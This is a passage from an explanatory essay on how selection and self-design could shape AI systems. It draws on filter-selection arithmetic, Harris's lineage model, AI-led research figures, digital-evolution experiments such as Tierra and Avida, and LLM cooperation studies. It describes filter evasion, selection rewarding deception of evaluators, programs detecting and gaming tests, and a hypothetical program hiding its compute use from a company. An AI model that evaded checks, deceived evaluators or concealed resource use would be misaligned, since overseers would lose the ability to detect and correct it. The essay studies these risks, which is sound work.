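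| Round | B's share before | Share of all systems removed | B's share after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 89% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 54% | 88% |
| 4 | 88% | 20% | 98.5% |

Type B is nine times as likely to survive, so the ratio of B to A rises ninefold in each round. The share of systems that the filter removes falls from 89% to 20%. A developer who didn't know about type B might take this as a sign that the systems were becoming safer.

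The calculation assumes that some systems can already evade the filter, that their copies inherit this ability, that A and B otherwise spread equally well, that nobody improves the filter, and that copies of the survivors replace the systems removed. Without this regrowth, three rounds would leave, on average, less than one of the original 100 systems, and the number of type B systems would have fallen too.

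Systems that evolve prompts or agent code can meet these assumptions fairly closely. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token-market runs, descendants of the leading founder made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when removals were random. The experiment had no safety filter, but it shows how completely one lineage can take over when replacements descend from survivors.

A company that trains a few large models has more options than a doctor treating an infection. It can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If developers in the example refilled the population from the original stock after every round, type B would never rise above 8%. Developers can also study a faulty system that passed their test and build a better test, or retrain the system to remove the fault. But retraining can make things worse if it removes only the visible signs of a fault and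 developers base the next version on the result.

Evasion may also reduce the number of copies a type leaves. If type B left only one ninth as many copies as type A between rounds, this would cancel out its advantage from evasion, and its share would stay at 1%.

The press release goes too far in claiming that any imperfect control will select most strongly for escape. A filter that removed 90% of each type would let many dangerous systems through but wouldn't favour either type. Developers therefore need to know which systems a filter misses as well as how many it catches.

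### How early to act

Müller and colleagues want regulation now. They cite the *precautionary principle* from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. They also point to tests in which AI systems copied themselves, which they think could allow uncontrolled evolution but did not result from it.

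Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He says that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also says that when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, COVID was causing far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a possible catastrophe might justify a stricter rule. His objection is stronger against a pause on all AI research, which would do much more harm than a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which he supports.

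The *PNAS* paper also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison, which meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new pandemic in advance and that stricter rules could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

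Boudry nevertheless thinks that some AI will probably go feral, by accident or by deliberate release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite needs its host, whereas a self-copying AI might only compete with people for electricity and computers. Competitors sometimes drive species extinct, and Boudry himself gives the example of the large animals that early humans wiped out. He adds, though, that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people.

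The first feral systems might be fairly mild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that return to the wild, notes that domestication can leave them poorly equipped to survive there, although many do. A reader of Boudry's first essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them. An escaped AI would likewise start with whatever helpfulness its developers had given it. How long it stayed helpful would depend on whether being helpful still enabled it to spread.

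### Thresholds and central control

For a regulator, the difference between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario is hard to enforce unless someone can measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- the system can replicate itself or create new instances
- changes to its prompts, memory, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions
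- it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its own instructions or merging models
- something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection
- it can act on the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented computers

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of each agent's descent, covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

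The records would be useful even if AI never went feral. A developer who found a fault in one agent could use them to trace its relatives, or to notice that all the systems passing a test shared an ancestor. The assessment is less complete, because Rana and Singh don't explain how to measure each of the five properties or how many should trigger controls. Their thresholds are therefore closer to a list of prohibitions than to measurements. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of the properties but ran in isolation, so a less capable agent with a payment account and access to rented computers could be more dangerous.

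Müller and colleagues recommend centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can come fairly close to this, because it can count the copies and switch them off. It still has to prevent theft of the weights, and it has less control over the prompts and agent code that customers write and share. A central controller could also make mistakes that affect every system at once, and would hold great power over everyone who relied on those systems.

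Once a company has released a model's weights openly, complete control is no longer realistic, because nobody can recall every copy and anyone who runs one can retrain it or remove a signature. The main decision therefore has to come before release, when the developer can test whether modified versions can copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. The tests would need to cover malicious retraining, because the model's descendants may behave much worse than the published version.

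Banning every open release would prevent some of these descendants but would also stop a lot of harmless use and outside research. A ban on self-replicating agents is narrower, though someone could still build one from public weights and ordinary software. Weights don't spread without a computer to run on, and a person usually still has to provide it. Cloud companies could refuse to run unsigned agents and check who is paying for large amounts of computing. These checks would miss private computers and stolen accounts, and agents able to use those would have an advantage over other agents.

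## What happens when AIs design their successors?

Breeders choose among the offspring that mating and mutation happen to produce. If an AI system designs its own successor, the options depend on the system's abilities, and people may only get to choose among its proposals. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, built his mathematical model around this situation. In the model, people control how much computing power each program gets but not what it designs.

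### A tree of programs

Harris places every program on a tree that branches without end. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. People set a program's fitness, f, by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants. They might base this on how well the program does some other job or on the impression it makes in conversation.

For example, suppose programs A and B each make up half of the population, with a fitness of 3 for A and 1 for B. People rewarded A for its own work, so its successors will make up 75% of the next generation. But A is a poor designer, with only a 20% chance of designing a good successor, so 15% of the next generation will be good programs from A and 60% will be bad ones.

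Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. In the standard biological model, a population therefore settles into a stable mix of variants. But an AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself, and its lineage would almost certainly never return to an earlier design by accident. Harris calculates that the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. He treats self-design as a one-way process, which need not reach a stable mix.

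Even with ordinary mutation, the fittest variant doesn't always win. Offspring of parents on a tall, narrow peak in the fitness landscape often land on the slopes below it, while offspring of parents on a low, broad hill mostly stay near the top. For a single trait, Harris's formula gives a growth factor of 1.24 per generation to a population on a peak of height 2 that is about as wide as a typical mutation is large. A population on a hill of height 1.4 that is ten times as wide has a growth factor of 1.33, so it outcompetes the first. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

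### The lineage exponent

The simplest lineages copy themselves exactly. If one is 10% fitter than its rival, the ratio of its population to its rival's grows by 10% per generation. If it starts with 1% of the total population, it reaches about 10% after 25 generations, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100.

When programs design new programs, fitness can change at every step. Harris's *lineage exponent*, g, is the long-run growth rate per generation of all of a program's descendants together:

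g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. For exact copiers, g equals fitness. In general, the lineage grows each generation by a factor equal to the average fitness of its current members, so g is the geometric mean of those averages over time. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 doubles and then halves, so its exponent g is 1. A lineage with a steady fitness of 1.1 will outgrow it, even though the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

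A program's own fitness has no effect on its exponent, as long as it isn't zero. For example, a star performer might have a fitness of 3 and descendants that all have a fitness of 1, while a good designer has a fitness of 1 and descendants that all have a fitness of 1.1. The performer's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing. The designer's lineage overtakes it after 13 generations and eventually takes over the population.

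The exponent can fall from parent to child but never rise, because a parent's lineage includes its child's. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and every program has one fitter and one less fit successor. The first step changes fitness by 0.5 and each later step by half as much as the one before, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. After two steps up and one down, a program has a fitness of 1.625, well above the original. But none of its descendants can exceed 1.75, so the line that always steps up eventually crowds them out.

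No test today could directly measure a program's lineage exponent, because the exponent depends on successors that don't exist yet. Developers who wanted to favour programs that design good successors would have to guess from the successors they had seen so far.

### When does fitness rise?

Selection doesn't always raise fitness in this model. People can give computing power only to programs that exist, so if every program designs successors less fit than itself, average fitness falls and may approach zero.

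An obvious precaution is to keep a copy of the old version. Harris's strongest results depend on a strict form of this called *η-locking*, in which every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. The locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies.

If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that the population concentrates at the highest fitness its lineages can reach. For example, if η is 5%, at least 5% of the offspring of a program with fitness 1.8 are locked copies. This locked line grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, however bad the program's other descendants are. Lineages that grow more slowly shrink as a share of the population. When a fitter program appears, it starts a faster-growing locked line, and the process repeats.

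The proof doesn't give the number of generations this takes. The maximum covers only programs that the original program's descendants can design, and there may be much better programs outside that set. In the end, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, so the design of new programs has nearly stopped.

A weaker condition, *η-preservation*, requires only that each program have a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Average fitness can then fluctuate forever, but its long-run geometric mean can't fall below η times the maximum reachable fitness. If η is 5%, that floor is only a twentieth of the maximum.

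Without an upper limit on fitness, even locking doesn't guarantee a population of fit programs. Harris describes a chain of programs in which each is so much fitter than the last that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs. If each program sends 5% of its offspring to locked copies, 5% to the next program in the chain and the rest to programs with zero fitness, about 90% of the population will have zero fitness at any time. Average fitness still rises without limit because the few fit programs are extremely fit.

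### High fitness, low utility

Programs with the same fitness can differ in their utility to people, so Harris uses the average utility at each level of fitness. If this average is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, η-locking with bounded fitness makes expected utility converge to the average for the fittest programs. That average could be high or low, depending on how useful the programs that attract the most computing power are to people.

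Rare disasters can also outweigh the benefits of a mostly good population. Suppose each ordinary program adds one unit of utility and each failed program subtracts 10 million. With one failure per million programs, average utility is about −9. If the failures all have low fitness, they become rarer over time, and the average eventually turns positive as long as the damage from each failure has a limit. If the damage has no limit, expected utility can fall towards minus infinity while fitness converges to its maximum. In Harris's model, no disaster can stop the process, but in reality an irreversible disaster in the fifth generation would make the long-run average irrelevant.

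Harris then splits fitness into a part that comes from genuine capability and a part that comes from deceiving the evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that the two evolve independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires the contributions from both capability (f_C) and deception (f_D) to reach their maximums. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception only up to 0.1, selection still drives deception's contribution up to 0.1.

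Deception spreads more slowly when its reward is smaller. If AIs copy themselves exactly and all get a fitness of 10 from capability, a lineage that gains 1 extra point from deception grows from 1% of the population to half in 49 generations. If it gains only 0.1, this takes 462 generations, which gives developers much longer to notice.

Selection works against deception if evaluators catch deceptive programs often enough and take away their computing power. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems don't face survival pressures. That description fits ordinary training better than Harris's model, in which computing power goes to the successors of programs that impress their evaluators.

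### Would objective tests help?

Harris tentatively recommends capping fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. If people don't judge the programs, the programs can't gain computing power by fooling them. He accepts that this wouldn't eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

This remedy is most convincing for work that a computer can check, such as a formal mathematical proof. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes another example, CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. It is much harder to test objectively whether the paper's question was worth asking. There is also no obvious objective test of whether an assistant gave wise advice, or would admit a mistake that nobody else could detect. If developers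 select only for what they can measure, the unmeasured qualities will improve or decline depending on how they correlate with the measured ones.

Developers could automate the assessment by having another AI grade these qualities. But a grader trained on people's ratings might share people's weaknesses, and programs could gain by fooling it in much the same way.

Programs can also cheat on objective tests. Volkswagen's engines passed a physical emissions test, and agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated an automatic detector. Neither had to persuade a human judge, but anyone who trusted the scores would have been misled about what the engine or agent did. A program that behaves well only when it recognises a test also misleads people, even if they never evaluate it themselves. Harris's remedy removes the reward for pleasing an evaluator but can leave a reward for concealment.

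The upper limit on fitness is another difficulty, because once every program gets full marks on a test, all have the same fitness, and a harmful program spreads as fast as a harmless one. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced about 20% of CORE-Bench results in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, leaving their scores little room to rise. Developers would have to keep replacing the test, and would need human judgement to choose each new one.

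People could still use their judgement without making it part of fitness. They might inspect a sample of programs and stop the whole process if they found deception, instead of deleting the deceptive programs and letting the others reproduce. Stopping everything gives no advantage to deceptive programs that the inspection missed. It would be expensive, though, and a company with close competitors might prefer to delete a few programs and continue.

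### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs can't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They also can't merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, although both are routine in real software development. A useful trick or a way of evading a test could therefore spread faster in reality than in the model.

In the model, a program's probabilities of designing different successors stay the same however people behave, so it can't respond to suspicious evaluators by designing a more careful successor. That may make the model too optimistic. It may also be too pessimistic, because people in the model never change the fitness function after discovering that it rewards deception. Real developers can, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

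Most of Harris's results describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit. A company that released two major models a year would take 25 years to produce 50 generations. Automated systems that rewrite agent code are much faster. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds in one experiment.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The model fits best when programs rather than engineers determine what the next generation is like. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures that give some idea of how close they are to this.

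Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

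The index is a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warnings that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Claude could also lead 26% of the work without making 26% of the important decisions. If Claude led most of the routine tasks while people made the few choices that shaped a new model's character, the model would still be largely a human design.

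Claude also writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, where the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

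OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a workday.

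Other figures from OpenAI suggest that the agents depend heavily on people. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, more capable than the intern, by March 2028.

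People at OpenAI also still decide how to allocate computing power, which determines fitness in Harris's model. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one lineage can therefore shift computing power to its rivals, which helps people only if those rivals are safer.

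Outsiders have had trouble checking the companies' claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research. It found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR had much better access for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish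 defending the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from information that companies choose to release.

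Harris's model needs variation as well as self-design, and a company that develops one main line of models produces little variation for selection to act on. Faults could still accumulate as each model helps to build the next. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that, under full self-improvement, occasional alignment faults could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems. This could happen without competition between lineages, through the copying term of the Price equation.

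People would probably need AI's help to find such faults. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

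## What evolves in software when no one sets the goal?

Nobody has let advanced AI systems copy themselves freely on the open internet to see what evolves. In the closest experiments, either short programs copy themselves in closed digital worlds, or the experimenters' software copies language-model agents in small populations. Parasites spread in some of these populations, while others became more cooperative or better at a task.

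### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer, in 1990 and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. He started it with one hand-written program, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions only copied the program. Ray set no task and gave no scores, but the copies competed for memory and processor time. Copying was slightly unreliable, so mutants appeared, and Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

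Short programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported that the smallest descendant had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some programs became shorter by losing the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They could do this because Tierra's programs located code by searching for a matching pattern, and the search could find a match in a neighbour's memory. In *parasites* (1996), Ray explains that these programs had lost almost half their code and could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts.

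A parasite cannot copy itself without a host nearby, which limits its spread. Ray's hosts had 80 instructions and his parasites had 45. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite with a host in reach copies itself 1.78 times as fast as the host. Parasites therefore increase relative to hosts only if they find a host more than 56% of the time. They start to decline once they have displaced enough hosts.

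The hosts also evolved. In one sequence that Ray recorded, parasites became so common that hosts were rare. Then hosts with 79 instructions appeared, which the parasites could not use, and came to dominate the memory. Other hosts became *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite ran their code, they captured its processor and used it to make more copies of themselves. Ray (1996) notes that hyper-parasites could eliminate parasites rapidly.

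With the parasites gone, hyper-parasites took over and formed a fairly uniform community of close relatives. According to a text in the Ars Electronica festival's archive, they evolved into cooperating programs that could replicate only in groups, by sharing control of the copying process. This fits Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping close relatives. Then a new kind of cheater appeared, which inserted itself between cooperating neighbours and briefly took control, so that they copied its code instead of their own.

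*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that complex ecologies appeared in Tierra the first time it ran without crashing. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. So exploitation and defences against it can both arise without much tuning. But Ray had designed the instructions to tolerate mutation, and his rules let programs run their neighbours' code.

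### Ofria's organisms and the test

Another story that Lehman and colleagues collected comes from Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, a digital world similar to Tierra. Its organisms can earn extra processor time by performing tasks, which lets them replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, without the effect of mutations that speed up replication. He therefore paused the system after every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

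Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, and then replicated faster than their parents once they were back in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

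This is a clear case of an adversarial pressure, because the test favored organisms that could defeat it, and they needed no intelligence or motive to do so. It also shows that a better check can work, here by measuring replication where it actually happened. Developers can similarly monitor AI systems after release, but bad advice or a concealed plan is much harder to detect than replication speed, a single number that Ofria could measure exactly.

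We can't tell from the story how common such evasion is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose the best from 90 submissions, so experiments in which a test worked were unlikely to be included.

### Self-replicators from random code

Ray and Ofria started with programs that could already copy themselves, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random ones. Its main experiments used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in an extended version of a minimal programming language. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, but there was no task and no measure of fitness.

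In 40% of runs, self-replicating programs took over within about 16,000 rounds, and they took over about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off random mutation. Self-replicators also arose in other programming languages, but never in one called SUBLEQ, where the shortest hand-written replicator is much longer than in the others. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

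Members of the same Google team revised this conclusion two years later. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that could spot a replicator before it took over. The original type of system, in which programs interact, tested about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Sampling completely random programs took about 29 million, but only about 450,000 when half of the bytes, on average, were valid instructions. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although a replicator could not spread without it.

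The ability to self-replicate doesn't guarantee a takeover. In the 2024 experiments, a working replicator planted in a fresh population took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. Other programs could overwrite it before it had made enough copies. An AI system that copied itself once might also fail to establish a population, although it would have better odds than a 64-byte program if it could choose a safe place for its copies.

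### When usefulness and copying evolve together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 niches, each with its own mathematical function to compute. A program that computed its function correctly was certain to interact with another program in that round, unless it was penalized for a long running time. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting. Solving the task didn't copy a program, so programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

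The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, and the number of tasks solved fell. Later, a compact replicator appeared that needed only a few bytes, which left room for code that solved tasks. As it took over, the number of tasks solved rose. The compact replicator took over even when there were no tasks, because it survived mutations better, but it did so faster when there were tasks. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, a different replicator took over consistently only if there were tasks to solve.

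The environment influenced how programs reproduced as well as what else they did. In the early replicators, code for copying competed for space with code for useful tasks, and later programs combined the two. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that useful AI systems will spread, but it depended on people having built a reward for usefulness into the environment. A program that solved its task but couldn't copy itself eventually disappeared.

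Some programs also behaved differently under test. When longer running times carried a penalty, a minority of runs produced programs that detected the test from a value in the processor. They stopped early during the test and kept running when they met another program. Unlike Ofria's organisms, they still did what the test was supposed to measure, because they gave the right answer and skipped only unnecessary work. Behaving differently under test therefore isn't always a sign of cheating.

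In a further comparison, the system copied programs automatically, and programs that needed no copying code solved more of the harder tasks. Each program had only 32 bytes, so copying code left less room for anything else. AI systems that people copy might have a similar advantage over feral ones, which would have to put effort into finding computers and avoiding deletion. The advantage would be smaller for a large model with plenty of spare ability.

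### Generosity among language models

Experiments with language-model agents are smaller, but the agents are much more like the AI systems in question. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play the Donor Game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource, and in each round half of the agents could give some to a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but an agent gains most by receiving gifts and giving nothing.

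Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not expect the agent they helped to return the favour. They could cooperate only through reputation. Before giving, an agent learned how much its partner had given in the previous round and something about that partner's earlier partner. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

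A simple theoretical condition for cooperation through reputation is

qb > c

where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, b is the benefit of a gift to the recipient and c is its cost to the donor. Since gifts double in value here, donors would need to know their partner's record more than half the time. Knowing it isn't always enough, though. If too many agents give to everyone, including those who never give, the selfish ones can spread again. Lasting cooperation requires agents to refuse selfish partners without damaging their own reputation.

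The selection rule was the same in every population, but the results depended on the model. In the best run of each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Claude's results also depended on how the population started. Cooperation grew in the three runs where the first generation donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average, and failed in the two that began at 44% and 47%.

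Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up some of their own resources to reduce a partner's. Claude populations ended up somewhat richer on average, although they used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. So punishment can support cooperation, but agents that punish too readily can undo the benefits of cooperation. In another test, giving agents a shorter record of past behaviour weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated Gemini's gains.

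All three models are now out of date, and five runs per model is a small sample. The agents also knew that the richest half would survive, so they could plan for it. Selection may not explain all of the change, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. Claude may tend to write generous strategies regardless of which agents survive, which would count as biased copying in the Price equation.

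The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues avoided both problems, because the agents didn't know the rules and a control population had no selection. Agents in the market that fined mistakes still ended up significantly more accurate than the control, so selection can make agents more useful as well as less. That market also kept more variety, with descendants of 5.1 of the 20 founders surviving on average, compared with 1.3 in the token market. But the agents never interacted, so the experiment can't show whether selection favours cheating or cooperation between them.

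Agents can also cooperate at people's expense. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. Their customers would presumably have been better off if the sellers had competed.

### Is selfishness the default?

Natural selection favours the traits that spread best, and these aren't always selfish. Tierra's parasites depended on features of their world. Losing code was an advantage because shorter programs took less computation to copy. Programs could also run their neighbours' code, and at first nothing prevented or penalised this. Parasites declined both when immunity blocked their access to other programs' code and when hyper-parasites put them at a heavy disadvantage.

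The same organisms can evolve to be honest or deceptive, depending on the conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe small robots that could switch on a blue light while looking for food and avoiding poison. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which helped others find it. When robots had to compete, some lit up at the poison after their rivals had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food. Others lit up at the food but drove behind it, which hid the light.

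Altruism can also survive because it is hard to separate from a trait the organism needs. In the Aevol simulation, digital organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. Researchers first set a small fitness penalty for producing it, then raised the penalty. Most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the genes often overlapped with genes needed for survival, so a mutation that removed one would probably damage the other. If an AI system's helpfulness depended on the same internal machinery as its skill, it would be similarly hard for selection to remove. Nobody has shown that current training creates such a connection.

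Easy copying, shared resources and weak enforcement could all occur together for escaped AI systems. For example, an agent might run on stolen accounts while the owners pay. An owner could shut it out by changing the password, much as hosts in Tierra became immune to parasites. Ordinary commercial AI differs because customers pay for its computing power and can stop.

### When parasites become milder

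Boudry points out that selection favours a virus for how well it spreads, not for the harm it does. Harm often comes with fast spread, but it can also shorten the time a virus has to spread. Suppose one virus infects three new hosts a day and kills its host after four days, causing 12 new infections. Another infects only one new host a day, but its host lives for 20 days, so the milder virus spreads further, with 20 new infections.

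This reasoning fails if the parasite can spread just as well after its host's death, or if several parasites share a host. In the second case, a restrained parasite may lose its host to a greedy one before it can benefit from restraint. Parasites are more likely to become partners when they pass from a host to its offspring, because they can then multiply only if the host does.

An AI program running on a company's computers might face a similar trade-off. If it used most of the computing power, engineers would probably notice within days. If it used 1%, it might last for years. Selection would then favour the program that used less, but only because it was harder to detect, and it might evolve to use more if detection stopped. Cooperation would be more stable if the program's copying depended on the company's success, for example because the company installed it in each new data centre.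 Even then, a program that benefits the company could harm everyone else.

Tierra had relatively harmless parasites from the beginning. In *Messenger*, Ray mentions parasites that didn't harm their hosts. Running a neighbour's code doesn't use it up, though the parasites still took memory that hosts could have used.

### From 32 bytes to a large model

In these digital worlds, a program can make a complete copy of itself with a few instructions because the world supplies everything else. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that such programs copy their description but not the means of turning it into an organism, which is part of the world's laws of physics. A large language model also needs outside resources to run, including suitable computers and electricity, but programs in Tierra do nothing equivalent to buying these or getting someone else to provide them.

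Prompts and agent code are a closer match, because they are short descriptions that run on machinery someone else supplies. They can multiply using few resources as long as they have access to a model.

The number of trials also differs greatly. Cicala and colleagues ran 524,288 programs for a million rounds, about 524 billion program-rounds in total. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a run with Claude cost $10.21, or about 8.5 cents per agent per generation. At that price, running 524 billion agents for one generation each would cost about $45 billion. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, at nine cents a run, it would cost about $390 million. Falling prices could reduce these figures, but blind trial and error on that scale is still impractical for most people.

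Language models may need far fewer trials. Most random changes to a short program break it or do nothing useful, while a language model can rewrite a prompt sensibly. Pilgrim and colleagues saw large changes in 25 rounds. The high cost of running AI is a reason to expect fewer generations, but each one could bring much larger changes.

Random programs also start with no habits, so everything they do has to appear by chance and survive selection. Language models start with dispositions from their training, and these strongly affected the results of the Donor Game, where one model grew more generous and another stingier under the same rules. The behavior of early generations in any feral AI population would probably depend at least as much on those dispositions as on the pressures that produced parasites in Tierra.

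## Does human evolution show what a trained AI will want?

If the first feral AI systems would act on dispositions from their training, it matters what those dispositions are. Many writers look to human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection is an optimisation process, meaning one that keeps whatever does better by some standard, and it produced human minds. The comparison requires only that training resemble selection closely enough for the human case to be informative, not that AI systems compete or reproduce.

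### Horns, claws and the will to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They describe intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, that helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. Animals have a survival instinct because their ancestors went through natural selection. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Zador and LeCun expect their intelligence to serve whatever goals people set. They do expect people to turn AI into weapons, perhaps even robot armies, but under human command.

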